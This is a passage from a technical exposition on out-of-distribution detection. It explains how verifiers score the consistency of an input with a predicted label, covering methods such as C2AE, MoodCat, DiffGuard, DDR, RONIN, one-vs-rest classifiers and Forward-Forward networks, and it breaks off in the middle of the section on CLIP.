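Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, keep the two separate. They train a diffusion model on true input-output pairs to estimate $p(x, y)$, then evaluate that estimate at test time on the input and the base model's prediction. For image classification, they supply the label as an extra image channel. During training, every pixel in that channel holds the true label, while at test time each pixel holds a label sampled from the classifier's probabilities. When the classifier's confidence is low, the channel is speckled, unlike anything in the training data, so low confidence reduces the score, as low density does. Such a score could reject both inputs in the bell-curve table.

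They tried this on CIFAR-10 after removing 90% of the truck images from the training set. The classifier's accuracy and the score were both low for trucks, and also for cats, even though the training set had plenty of cat images. Since some truck images remained, this tests a rare class rather than an unknown one.

Their main experiments are on regression, where the output is a whole field of numbers, such as the later state of a fluid. They trained the base model on a mixture of simulated flows and tested it on other types of flow. The joint density separated accurate from inaccurate predictions with an AUROC of 99.2%. The density of the input alone did not correlate with the error and was highest for a dataset on which the model made large errors. The output matters more here than in classification, partly because a predicted field has thousands of values, so a wrong field can change the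 joint density far more than a wrong choice among ten labels.

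## Generating an image from the label and comparing it with the input

Some verifiers rebuild the input but don't turn the result into a probability. A generator $G$ takes the input $x$ and the candidate label $y$ and produces a new image $x' = G(x, y)$. The consistency score is then the negative of a distance $d$ between the two images:

$$s(x, y) = -\,d\big(x, G(x, y)\big)$$

If the label fits the input, the generator has little to change, so a horse labelled "horse" should produce nearly the same picture. An elephant labelled "horse" should produce a picture with horse-like features, far from the original. The distance between the two pictures can compare shapes, textures or the features of a trained network, so it need not count every wrong pixel, as a pixel density does.

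The generator is conditioned on both the image and the label, which conflict whenever the label is wrong, as when an elephant is labelled "horse". If the generator follows only the image, it copies the elephant. The score is then a plain reconstruction error, with the weakness that Javid and colleagues point out. If it follows only the label, it draws a typical horse. A galloping brown horse may differ from that drawing, pixel by pixel, about as much as an elephant does, so the verifier would reject both. A good generator takes the pose, colours and background from the image and the class from the label. The main methods differ in how they enforce this division.

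### C2AE: a decoder trained on wrong labels

*C2AE* (Oza and Patel, 2019) adds a decoder to an ordinary classifier. The classifier's lower part, the encoder, turns an image into features $z$, and its upper part turns $z$ into class probabilities. After training the classifier as usual, *C2AE* freezes both parts and trains the decoder to rebuild the image from $z$ and a label.

The label enters as a vector $l$ with +1 in the position of the chosen class and −1 everywhere else. Two small networks convert it into a scale $\gamma(l)$ and a shift $\beta(l)$ for the features, a technique known as FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation). The decoder receives

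$$z_l = \gamma(l) \odot z + \beta(l)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication element by element.

Each training image $x$ passes through the decoder twice. With its true label, the decoder should reproduce $x$. With a random wrong label, the decoder should instead produce $x^{\text{other}}$, a training image from a different class. The loss is

$$L = \alpha\, \big\| x - \tilde{x}_{\text{match}} \big\|_1 + (1 - \alpha)\, \big\| x^{\text{other}} - \tilde{x}_{\text{mismatch}} \big\|_1$$

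where the tildes mark the decoder's two outputs and $\alpha = 0.9$. Since $x^{\text{other}}$ is a random choice, the decoder can't predict it. The best it can do under absolute error is to output the median of the possible targets at each pixel, which is probably a blur. In effect, the second term teaches the decoder to spoil the picture when features and label disagree. Oza and Patel argue that this imitates an unknown class, for which every label is wrong.

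The decoder can detect a disagreement between $z$ and the label only if $z$ contains class information. It does here because the encoder comes from a classifier, whereas Deep Verifier Networks are designed to remove class information from the code. The drawback is that the decoder depends on the base classifier's features. If an elephant's features resemble a horse's, they may not conflict with the label "horse". The reconstruction error will then be high only if the decoder reconstructs elephants poorly.

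Oza and Patel set the threshold without OOD examples, but not by the usual 95% rule. They collect reconstruction errors on the training images under right and wrong labels, and choose the $\tau$ that minimizes

$$(1 - p_u)\, P(\text{match error} > \tau) + p_u\, P(\text{mismatch error} < \tau)$$

Here $p_u$ is a guess at how often unknown inputs will occur, and a higher guess gives a stricter threshold. The best threshold $\tau$ lies where the largest match errors overlap with the smallest mismatch errors. Few examples fall there, so the method fits generalized Pareto distributions, a standard model for extreme values, to these two tails. It assumes that errors on training images resemble errors on new ones. The reported histograms for house numbers support this assumption, but an overfitted decoder would make the threshold too strict.

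At test time, C2AE checks whether any known label fits the image, even if the predicted one doesn't. It decodes the image once under every known label and compares the smallest error with the threshold. If that error is below the threshold, the system outputs the classifier's prediction, even if another label gave the smallest error. A horse that the classifier labels "giraffe" can therefore pass because it reconstructs well as "horse", and the output will still be "giraffe". An OOD input also has as many chances to pass as there are labels. Checking only the predicted label would avoid both problems, as well as the long test time that Oza and Patel acknowledge.

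An ablation test on photographs of faces used 12 known people and up to 5,705 unknown ones. As the number of unknown people grew, the performance of a plain decoder without labels fell rapidly, while that of the version with labels and mismatch training stayed fairly stable. The two versions also used different threshold rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label.

### MoodCat: hiding part of the image

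MoodCat (Masked OOD Catcher), from Yang, Gao and Xu's *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Semantic Mismatch under Masking* (2022), weakens the image condition by hiding part of the input. It is designed to run once, with the predicted label, which is all it needs from the base classifier.

MoodCat first masks a random 10% to 30% of the image. If the image is a photograph of a horse, the unmasked part usually still shows enough, such as legs or a mane, for the generator to complete the horse. In an OOD image, the mask hides some of the evidence against the label and leaves a gap for the generator to fill with something that fits the label.

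An encoder then compresses the masked image into a code $z$ of 128 numbers, with the same Kullback–Leibler penalty as in a variational autoencoder. A decoder produces a complete image from $z$ and the label. The label enters through class-conditional batch normalization, in which the decoder standardizes its internal features, then scales and shifts them by amounts that depend on the class. This resembles FiLM, but here it acts inside the decoder.

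The encoder and decoder train together on images with their true labels. Part of the loss measures how closely the generated image matches the original, in pixel values and in SSIM, a measure of structural similarity. The rest is an adversarial loss. Another network, the discriminator, learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The discriminator classifies both the whole image and each pixel, which encourages a plausible overall shape and realistic detail.

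MoodCat's generator never trains on a wrong label, unlike the decoder in C2AE, and MoodCat doesn't penalize class information in the code as Deep Verifier Networks does. The generator may therefore take the class from the code instead of the label. The mask, the small code and the Kullback–Leibler penalty only make it harder for the code to carry all the information in the image. Yang and colleagues illustrate the intended result with a traffic-sign classifier. Given a stop sign labelled "stop", the generator reproduces it almost unchanged, but given a car with the same label, it produces an image that looks more like a stop sign than a car.

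### The scorer in MoodCat

Comparing the two images is a separate problem, for which MoodCat uses a trained binary classifier $C$ and two ready-made similarity measures. The binary classifier receives the original image, the synthesis and the label. For each training image $x$ with true label $y$, the generator produces one synthesis $x'_y$ under that label and another, $x'_{y'}$, under a random wrong label $y'$. The binary classifier minimizes a hinge loss:

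$$L_C = \max\big(0,\; 1 - C(x, x'_y, y)\big) + \max\big(0,\; 1 + C(x, x'_{y'}, y')\big)$$

The loss is zero once the matching case scores at least +1 and the mismatched case at most −1. If they score 0.4 and −1.5, the loss is 0.6, all of it from the matching case. Pushing scores past these thresholds doesn't reduce the loss further, so training concentrates on pairs that are still close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

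This training uses familiar images with wrong labels instead of OOD images. The scorer therefore has to generalize from training examples such as a horse redrawn as a giraffe to OOD inputs such as an elephant redrawn as a horse. It may also make little use of the generated image, because it receives $x$ and the label as well and could learn to judge whether those two match.

The similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS, compare the activations that two images produce in a pretrained network. They tolerate small differences that would add up to a large pixel error. MoodCat rejects an input if any of the three scorers classifies it as OOD. This can catch more OOD inputs, but it also combines the false alarms of all three. If those false alarms were independent, each scorer would have to accept about 98.3% of in-distribution inputs for 95% to pass all three.

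Unlabelled images, which may be a mixture of in-distribution and OOD, can supply more mismatches for the binary classifier. A classifier trained on the known classes first gives each image a provisional label. The generator then redraws the image using a different label, chosen at random, and the result serves as a negative example. The random label is always wrong if the image is OOD or if its provisional label is correct. If an in-distribution image has a wrong provisional label, the random label could be the true one, and the example would not be a mismatch. With ten classes and a classifier that is 95% accurate, this would affect about 0.6% of the in-distribution images (5% divided by nine). Yang and colleagues improved detection by using Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, in this way.

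In the paper's appendix, Yang describes several failures. MoodCat accepted a picture of cattle labelled "horse" because the visible legs and tail suited the label and the synthesized image closely resembled the original. It wrongly rejected unusual members of known classes, such as a blue frog and an ostrich with its head down. It also rejected images in which the mask covered the whole object, since the generator could not then recover the object's appearance.

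### DiffGuard: turning the image into noise and back

Yang and colleagues tested MoodCat on small images. Training an adversarial generator conditioned on both an image and a label, which may conflict, is difficult at the scale of ImageNet. *DIFFGUARD* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead uses diffusion models already trained on the in-distribution data, without changing their weights. The input image determines where the generation starts, and the label is used to correct each step.

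To find the starting point, DiffGuard runs the image backwards through DDIM, a way of sampling from a diffusion model without adding fresh random noise at each step. As before, $x_t$ is the image at noise level $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the noise in it. From these, one can estimate the clean image:

$$\hat{x}_0(x_t) = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

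Each inversion step recombines this estimate with the predicted noise at the next higher noise level:

$$x_{t+1} = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_{t+1}}\;\hat{x}_0(x_t) + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_{t+1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$$

Generation uses the same formula in the other direction, with $t-1$ in place of $t+1$. The noise therefore encodes this particular image, and if DiffGuard denoised it without a label, it would get back roughly the original.

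DiffGuard instead steers the return journey towards the predicted label $\hat{y}$. One way to do this, classifier guidance, changes the predicted noise in the direction that makes $\hat{y}$ more probable:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - s\,\sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\;\nabla_{x_t} \log p(\hat{y} \mid x_t)$$

The number $s$ sets the strength. (Gao and colleagues print a plus sign, which for positive $s$ would steer away from the label.)

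Classifier guidance normally uses a classifier trained on noisy images. On ImageNet, that classifier disagreed with the base classifier on nearly 35% of images, so it could steer generation towards an image that the base classifier would label differently. Gao and colleagues instead take the gradient from the base classifier. Because its accuracy drops sharply on noisy images, they give it the estimated clean image $\hat{x}_0(x_t)$, on which it remains accurate at much higher noise levels.

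The resulting gradient is small and flat, so they also blank out random patches of the estimate before classifying it, a form of data augmentation called cutout. The gradient becomes

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p\big(\hat{y} \mid \text{cutout}(\hat{x}_0(x_t))\big)$$

and they can add up gradients from several different cutouts. The softmax formula suggests why a confident classifier gives little guidance. The derivative of $\log p_{\hat{y}}$ with respect to the logit of $\hat{y}$ is $1 - p_{\hat{y}}$, which is only 0.02 when the classifier is 98% confident. Without cutout, guidance could therefore be weakest for confident mistakes, the very cases in which the verifier matters most. Hiding a patch can lower the confidence and strengthen the gradient.

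The other way, classifier-free guidance, uses a diffusion model that can predict the noise with or without a label. It takes the difference between the two predictions and multiplies it by a strength $\omega$:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) + \omega\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, \hat{y}) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

where $\varnothing$ means "no label". At $\omega = 0$ the label has no influence, and values above 1 exaggerate it. This needs no gradient from the base classifier, but DiffGuard still uses the base classifier to decide *where* to apply the guidance. A class activation map shows which regions of the image contributed most to the prediction. DiffGuard applies the label inside those regions and uses the unlabelled prediction everywhere else.

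Finally, DiffGuard compares the input with the regenerated image. On ImageNet it uses DISTS, which is less sensitive to changes in brightness than pixel error is. DISTS relies on a network trained on ImageNet, so it may not suit the tiny images of CIFAR-10. For those, DiffGuard compares the base classifier's logits for the two images.

### When to stop adding noise

Adding more noise lets the label change the image more, but makes the original harder to recover. At very high noise levels, even the estimated clean image is too poor for the classifier's guidance to be useful. The version of DiffGuard that uses classifier guidance therefore stops the inversion early.

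DiffGuard decides separately for each image when to stop adding noise. After each step, it compares the noisy image with the input, using either DISTS or the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel error. It stops when the difference passes a threshold, which Gao and colleagues set to the typical degradation after about 600 of the 1,000 noise levels. One threshold they tested, a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 6.39 decibels, corresponds to a typical pixel error of nearly half the full brightness range.

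DiffGuard found that in-distribution images degraded faster than OOD images. They therefore stop earlier and undergo fewer guided steps when the image is regenerated, which helps preserve them. This difference is useful, but it doesn't check the label, because the rate of degradation depends only on the image and the diffusion model. Part of DiffGuard's ability to detect OOD inputs could therefore come from how familiar the image is to the diffusion model.

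### A horse and an elephant in DiffGuard

Suppose the base classifier knows horses and giraffes, and labels both a horse and an elephant "horse". If classifier guidance works as intended, the two images proceed as follows:

| Stage | Horse labelled "horse" | Elephant labelled "horse" |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion | Degrades quickly and stops early | Degrades more slowly and continues longer |
| Guided regeneration | Already looks like a horse, so the gradient changes little | The gradient adds features that make "horse" more probable |
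| Result | Nearly the same horse | An animal with the elephant's pose and some features of a horse |
| Comparison | Small distance, accept | Large distance, reject |

With classifier-free guidance, the activation map might cover the head and legs of both animals. DiffGuard would redraw those parts under the label "horse" and use the unlabelled model for the surrounding grass, so the grass would add little to either distance.

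The elephant could still pass the check if it stands in the distance, because the part that changes may be too small to affect the overall distance much. *Supplementary for DIFFGUARD* shows failures of this kind, as well as cases where the OOD object already resembled the predicted class. In both groups, the regenerated image showed features of the label but stayed too close to the input for the similarity measure to separate them. The horse could also fail the check, since DiffGuard had trouble reproducing known objects at an unusual scale and classes whose images are often dark or nearly one colour, such as jellyfish.

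### Too little guidance and too much

Gao and colleagues point out that increasing the guidance strength $\omega$ can both help and hurt detection. With weak guidance, the elephant remains an elephant, and its distance is no larger than the horse's. Strong guidance turns the elephant into a horse but also changes the real horse, perhaps giving it a different head or coat, so both distances are large. Detection depends on the gap between the two distances, so it works best at an intermediate strength.

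Restricting the guidance to active regions protects the background, which widens the gap. Gao and colleagues found that a cut-point of about 0.2 on the activation map gave the highest AUROC. A higher cut-point left too small an area to show the mismatch, and applying the label to the whole image also gave worse results.

The number of denoising steps matters for a similar reason. More steps usually produce a better image, but they also apply the guidance more often. In a test of 5 to 100 steps, AUROC peaked at 25 for the diffusion model with classifier-free guidance. Gao and colleagues found both this number and the cut-point by measuring AUROC on OOD datasets, so the best settings for other OOD inputs could differ.

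The mask in MoodCat plays a comparable role. Covering 30% of every image removed fine detail from the generated images, while covering none of the image made detection slightly worse. Yang and colleagues randomly vary how much of the image is covered.

To control this balance, DiffGuard relies more heavily on the base classifier, which supplies the gradient or the activation map as well as the label. Following the gradient can raise the probability of "horse" without producing anything a person would recognize as a horse. *Supplementary for DIFFGUARD* reports that classifier guidance sometimes added such unrealistic features.

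### Comparing features instead of pictures

Even with a well-balanced generator, detection works poorly if the distance measures the wrong thing. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Perceptual Distance* that image similarity measures can rank OOD images as closer matches than familiar ones, because a familiar image full of unusual detail may differ a lot from its regenerated version, while an OOD image may share enough textures with its own to seem close. Their method, DDR, also regenerates the image under the predicted label, but compares the base classifier's responses to the two images.

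It does so in two ways. One is the Mahalanobis distance $D(x, x')$ between their features. The other is the ratio of their energy scores, which are higher for familiar images. The combined score is

$$S_{\text{DDR}}(x) = \frac{\lambda}{D(x, x')} + (1 - \lambda)\,\frac{S_{\text{energy}}(x)}{S_{\text{energy}}(x')}$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$. Take the elephant with an energy score of 2.02, and suppose it comes back as a horse with a score of 12.02. The ratio is 0.17. A horse that scores 12.02 both before and after has a ratio of 1.

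Before the comparison, DDR removes unusual components from the regenerated image's features and logits by keeping only the main directions of variation in the training data. This helps because the regenerated image is meant to represent the known classes. Doing the same to the input would erase the signs that it is OOD. On four OOD datasets with ImageNet as the in-distribution data, removing these components from the regenerated image raised average AUROC from 80.5% to 84.7%, while removing them from the input alone reduced it to 67.4%. Fang and colleagues also found that regenerating the image with the predicted label worked better than regenerating it without one.

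Comparing features filters out irrelevant visual differences, but like other verifiers that work on features, DDR also inherits the base classifier's blind spots.

### Filling in what the verifier has hidden

Recent work also uses MoodCat's masking with diffusion models. The counterfeit detector in *Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection* receives a scan of a printed pattern and the digital template from which the genuine version was printed. Its model reconstructs the template from the scan, the printer's name and the template itself. If the model received the whole template, it could achieve a low error by copying it, so the detector hides alternate squares of the template, as on a chessboard, and measures the error only on those squares. It then repeats the process with the other squares hidden and averages the two errors.

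Much like C2AE, this system tries the name of every authorized printer and keeps the one with the lowest noise-prediction error, rather than taking the label from a base classifier. Counterfeits retain traces of the genuine print they were copied from, and in 82% to 94% of cases the system chose the printer of that original. The label is therefore usually right about the pattern's origin, and the system rejects the counterfeit because reprinting damaged the pattern. The detector accepted 1% of counterfeits on average and wrongly rejected 10% of genuine prints.

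*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. Its method, RONIN, erases most or all of the box's contents and uses a general text-to-image model to fill the gap, with the predicted label as the prompt. In the paper's example, a detector labels two deer "sheep", and the model generates sheep in their place.

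This puts nearly all the weight on the label, since the image condition is little more than the object's surroundings. A correctly labelled car may come back as a different car. The comparison therefore has to look past such details, and RONIN combines three similarities between feature vectors:

$$S_{\text{RONIN}} = \frac{\text{sim}(\text{original}, \text{label})^{a} \times \text{sim}(\text{original}, \text{inpainted})^{b}}{\text{sim}(\text{inpainted}, \text{label})}$$

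The exponents $a$ and $b$ set the balance between the two terms in the numerator. The denominator corrects for labels that tend to have high or low similarity to any image. RONIN computes the similarities that involve a label with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

For near-OOD objects, Nguyen and colleagues make the prompt more specific. If the label is "horse", they look up related classes outside the known list, such as donkey, zebra and mule, and tell the model not to generate them. An image of a donkey labelled "horse" should then change more. Someone has to anticipate the likely confusions, although a language model or a knowledge graph can supply the list.

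RONIN needs no training on the known classes, but its text-to-image model was probably trained on images of many of the "unknown" objects. This is useful in practice but makes comparisons with verifiers trained only on in-distribution data unfair. Fang and colleagues excluded one popular type of diffusion model from their experiments because part of it had been trained on far more than ImageNet.

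The generated picture doesn't have to be good. *Detecting Out of Distribution Objects* (Nguyen, 2026), the supplement to the RONIN paper, reports AUROCs of about 92% with five denoising steps and 88% to 90% with a model that needs only one. RONIN also measures the similarity between the original object and the label directly, so it does not depend entirely on the generated picture.

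## Training a network to judge input-label pairs directly

A verifier can take an input and a candidate label and output a single number, without generating anything. It learns from examples which pairs belong together. In a labelled training set, each image with its own label is a true pair, and shuffling the labels among the images gives mismatched pairs. MoodCat's binary classifier trains in a similar way, but it also receives a generated image. Without the generator, the verifier needs only one pass through one network, and its training objective is simple enough to work out exactly what it estimates.

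### What the verifier estimates

Let $T(x, y)$ be the verifier's output and let $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ be the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the verifier trains on equal numbers of true and shuffled pairs and minimizes the usual loss for a yes-or-no question:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\big[\log \sigma(T(x,y))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(y)}\big[\log\big(1 - \sigma(T(x,y))\big)\big]$$

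True pairs follow the joint distribution $p(x,y)$. Shuffling breaks the link between image and label, so shuffled pairs follow the product $p(x)\,p(y)$. For one particular pair, call these two densities $a$ and $b$. The pair contributes $-a \log \sigma(T) - b \log(1 - \sigma(T))$ to the loss, which is smallest when $\sigma(T) = a/(a+b)$. Solving for $T$ gives $\log(a/b)$, so the ideal verifier outputs

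$$T^*(x,y) = \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$$

Suppose there are ten equally common classes. A clear picture of a horse is always labelled "horse" in the true pairs, and shuffling gives it that label one time in ten, so the ratio $a/b$ for this pair is 10. With any other label, the ratio is 0.

This quantity equals the input's log density given the label minus its log density without the label, so it is the classifier's confidence corrected for how common the label is. In the example with two bell curves, an input at 20 labelled "right" gets the highest possible score, $\log 2$ or 0.69, while an input at 0.1 gets 0.18. The threshold that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass is about 0.53, so the ideal verifier accepts the input at 20 and rejects the one at 0.1, as a threshold on confidence would.

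The correction for common labels can do harm. If one class makes up half the data and another 1%, a score threshold of 0.5 accepts the common label only when the classifier gives it a probability of at least 82%, but accepts the rare label at 1.6%. Adding $\log p(y)$ back to the score removes this bias and leaves the log of the classifier's confidence.

On familiar inputs, therefore, an ideal verifier of this kind provides no information that an ideal classifier lacks. A real verifier may get some images right that the base classifier gets wrong, but an ordinary second classifier would offer the same benefit. Any advantage specific to OOD inputs must come from how the verifier behaves outside its training data, where the loss does not constrain it.

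A pair verifier differs from a softmax classifier in a way that could help detect unfamiliar inputs. For an ideal verifier, $\sum_y p(y)\,e^{T^*(x,y)} = 1$ on every familiar input, because the probabilities $p(y \mid x)$ add up to one. Softmax imposes this sum on all inputs, including unfamiliar ones such as elephants. A pair verifier learns it only from the training data, so it could give an elephant a low score for every label. But it could also give every label a high score, and the mathematics gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

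### A small experiment with handwritten digits

Choi and Lee (2020), in *Combating the Instability of Mutual Information-based Losses via Regularization*, trained such networks to estimate mutual information. The average of $T^*$ over true pairs is the mutual information between inputs and labels. If each image has only one possible label and the classes are equally common, this equals $\log 10 = 2.303$ for CIFAR-10 and $\log 100 = 4.605$ for CIFAR-100. Most of the six losses they tried gave estimates close to these values, about 2.30 for CIFAR-10 and between 4.5 and 4.6 for CIFAR-100.

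In their design, $T(x, y)$ is the logit for label $y$ from an ordinary image classifier, so the same network can act as a classifier or a verifier. One of the six losses is equivalent to normal softmax training and reached 84.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other five ranged from 83.8% to 86.2%. Training on pairs thus produced roughly as good a classifier as the usual method, which fits the derivation.

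In an appendix, Choi and Lee tested the CIFAR-10 network on OOD inputs. They plotted $e^{T(x,y)}$, the estimated ratio, for several sets of pairs. True training pairs clustered around 10, and most shuffled pairs were at 0. Test images gave similar results, except for some that the network misjudged. The network rated nearly all pairs with handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as unlikely, and Choi and Lee suggest that its outputs may be useful for OOD detection.

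The result is weaker than it looks. Choi and Lee's notation suggests that each digit kept its MNIST label, so a handwritten 3 would count as a "cat", the CIFAR-10 class with index 3. Because these labels are arbitrary, even a classifier that confidently assigned every digit to some CIFAR-10 class would rate about nine in ten of the pairs as unlikely. In use, a verifier receives the base classifier's predicted label, which is the one most likely to score well. Choi and Lee reported neither a test with predicted labels nor an AUROC.

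The ideal score of a pair that never occurs is $\log 0$, or minus infinity, so training keeps pushing the scores of mismatched pairs down and can diverge. In Choi and Lee's tests on a toy problem with 16 symbols, two of the losses gave good estimates with batches of 100 examples but diverged with batches of 32. They fixed this by adding a penalty that keeps the average of $e^{T}$ over shuffled pairs near a constant.

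### One yes-or-no question for each label

The simplest network of this kind is a one-vs-rest classifier, which treats each of the $K$ labels as a separate yes-or-no question. Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, replace softmax with $K$ independent sigmoids and minimize

$$L = -\log \sigma(f_y(x)) - \sum_{k \neq y} \log\big(1 - \sigma(f_k(x))\big)$$

Each training image appears once with its true label $y$ and once with each wrong label. The probabilities need not add up to one, so the network can give every label a low probability. Suppose the only labels are "horse" and "giraffe", and an image of an elephant gets logits of −2 and −3. Softmax gives "horse" a probability of 73%, while the sigmoids give 12% for "horse" and 5% for "giraffe".

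Leaving out chance matches changes the ideal logit slightly, to $\log\big[p(y \mid x)/(1 - p(y \mid x))\big]$, the log odds of the label. Drawing one random wrong label per image instead of using them all just adds the constant $\log(K-1)$. Either way, the score still depends only on the classifier's probability.

*Unified Classification and Rejection* (Cheng, Zhang and Liu, 2023) argues that one-vs-rest training has the potential to reject OOD inputs because the "rest" implicitly includes them. But the "rest" in the training set contains only other known classes. If the known classes are horses and giraffes, the network can learn to identify horses by their short necks, and would then accept an elephant as a horse. This weakness affects every verifier whose only negative examples are familiar images with wrong labels, because it never trains on an image for which all the labels are wrong.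 *Supervision Adaptation Balancing In-distribution Generalization and Out-of-distribution Detection* (Zhao, Cao and Lin, 2022) addresses this by adding OOD images to the training set and training the network to separate each class from them.

Padhy and colleagues change the logits instead. Ordinary logits can grow without limit far from the training data, as in the theorem of Hein and colleagues. Padhy and colleagues use the negative distance between the features $h(x)$ and a learned centre $w_k$ for each class:

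$$p_k(x) = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\|h(x) - w_k\|}}$$

(The paper's formula has a minus sign in the exponent, which would give values of 1 or more.) The probability is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 in every direction. Softmax over the same distances works less well because it compares them with one another, so an input far from every centre still gets a confident label.

On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the one-vs-rest networks were as accurate as softmax, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. The distance-based version did best. It also improved results on intent classification, where the input is a user's request in words and the label is its purpose. Yet its AUROC for OOD detection was poor. Padhy and colleagues explain that misclassified in-distribution images and OOD images received similarly low confidences, and rejecting both lowers the score on the usual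 OOD test. They also found the distance-based version hard to train on data with as many classes as ImageNet.

Cheng and colleagues turn the $K$ answers into $K+1$ probabilities, the last for "OOD", using the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, a set of rules for combining separate pieces of evidence:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{1 + \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}, \qquad p_{\text{OOD}}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

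This is a softmax with one extra label whose logit is fixed at 0. For the elephant with logits of −2 and −3, it gives 84% for "OOD" and 11% for "horse". At temperature 1, $p_{\text{OOD}}$ equals $\sigma(-S_{\text{energy}}(x))$, so it ranks inputs exactly as the energy score does. Any improvement over the energy score of a normal classifier must therefore come from the training.

The formula can also assign too much OOD probability to an input that is ambiguous but familiar. If a blurred but familiar picture is equally likely to be a horse or a giraffe, the ideal one-vs-rest logits are both 0, and the formula assigns a probability of one third each to "horse", "giraffe" and "OOD".

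Cheng and colleagues note that one-vs-rest training alone did not raise AUROC in earlier work. They therefore combine it with class centres, called prototypes, and with ordinary cross-entropy training to protect accuracy. They report that one network achieves competitive results for classification, OOD detection and finding misclassified images. Because they combine these methods, it is hard to attribute the results to one-vs-rest training alone.

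### Writing the label into the input

In a one-vs-rest classifier, the label only selects which output to read. The Forward-Forward algorithm makes the label part of the input, so the label can affect every layer. Geoffrey Hinton proposed the algorithm in 2022 as a way to train networks without backpropagation, the standard procedure that sends error signals backwards through all the layers.

Ortiz Torres, Lange and Raulf (2025), in *On Advancements of the Forward-Forward Algorithm*, describe the steps for MNIST. The first pixels of each image are overwritten with a code for the label, ten values of which one is 1 and the rest are 0. A positive example contains the right label and a negative example a random wrong one. Each layer then learns separately to be active for positive examples and quiet for negative ones. Its activity, called goodness, is the sum of its squared outputs:

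$$g(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)^2$$

and the loss for one positive and one negative example is

$$L = \log\big(1 + e^{\theta - g(x_{\text{pos}})}\big) + \log\big(1 + e^{g(x_{\text{neg}}) - \theta}\big)$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold. This is the yes-or-no loss from the start of the section, with $T = g - \theta$, so every layer is a small pair verifier. Each layer's output is rescaled before it goes to the next one, which would otherwise be able to read off the goodness already computed instead of learning anything new.

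To classify an image, the network tries every label and picks the one with the highest total goodness. Ortiz Torres and colleagues measured error rates of 5% to 7% on MNIST and 41% to 48% on CIFAR-10 with this procedure. An improved version cut these to 0.7% and 18.2%, but it is closer to an ordinary classifier. It gives each class its own group of channels in every layer instead of writing labels into the images, and it trains the groups against one another with a softmax.

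A natural verifier would use the goodness of the predicted label as its consistency score. Terres-Escudero, Del Ser and colleagues (2024), in *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a different score, based on distances between activation vectors. They first record $\mathcal{L}_{c,p}$, the activations that training images of true class $c$ produce when the input contains label $p$. A new image $x$ goes through the network once with every label, giving activations $h(x, p)$. Its distance from the known classes is

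$$s(x) = \min_c \sum_p \hat{d}\big(h(x,p), \mathcal{L}_{c,p}\big)^{\beta}$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the distance to the nearest recorded vector, $\beta$ is a scaling exponent, and a large $s(x)$ marks the image as OOD. To count as a horse, an image must react like a horse to "horse" and also like a horse to "giraffe". This uses wrong labels as additional probes, but, like C2AE, it checks whether any known class fits rather than whether the predicted one does.

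Low activity in these networks caused an unexpected problem. An unfamiliar image can leave a layer almost inactive, and the resulting near-zero vector may be closer to the recorded vectors than an active vector from a familiar image is. With Japanese characters as the in-distribution data and pictures of clothing as OOD, the conventional network's AUROC fell to 18%, far below chance. Classifying an image as OOD when its vector was closer to zero than to any class raised the AUROC to 84%.

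Terres-Escudero and colleagues tested the corrected method on 20 pairings of small greyscale datasets. Average AUROC was 92.8% for the conventional network, and 92.3% and 89.9% for two spiking versions, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses. ODIN averaged 81.0%, and SCP, an earlier method for spiking networks, averaged 84.4%. But ODIN did better than the Forward-Forward networks in several cases. With letters as the in-distribution data and characters from other alphabets as OOD, it reached 97%, compared with 81% to 85% for the Forward-Forward networks.

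The figures for SCP and ODIN come from an earlier paper and from networks trained by backpropagation, so the methods being compared differ in network as well as score. On colour images, the Forward-Forward layers needed features from a network already trained on ImageNet. The average AUROCs were 82.9%, 83.8% and 72.9%, compared with 73.7% for SCP and 73.5% for ODIN. The experiments support using distances between label-dependent activations as an OOD score, but they do not show whether goodness itself would work.

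### Matching an image with the name of a label

All the verifiers described so far treat a label as a number in a list, but an image-text model can use the label's name. The best-known example is CLIP, which RONIN uses to compare images with labels. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for a text. The cosine similarity of the two vectors, $\text{sim}(x, t)$, measures how well image $x$ and text $t$ match.

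CLIP's training is another way of separating true pairs from mismatched ones. As Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, set out, the loss for a batch of $N$ images and their captions is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(x_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\text{sim}(x_i,t_j)/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(x_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\text{sim}(x_j,t_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

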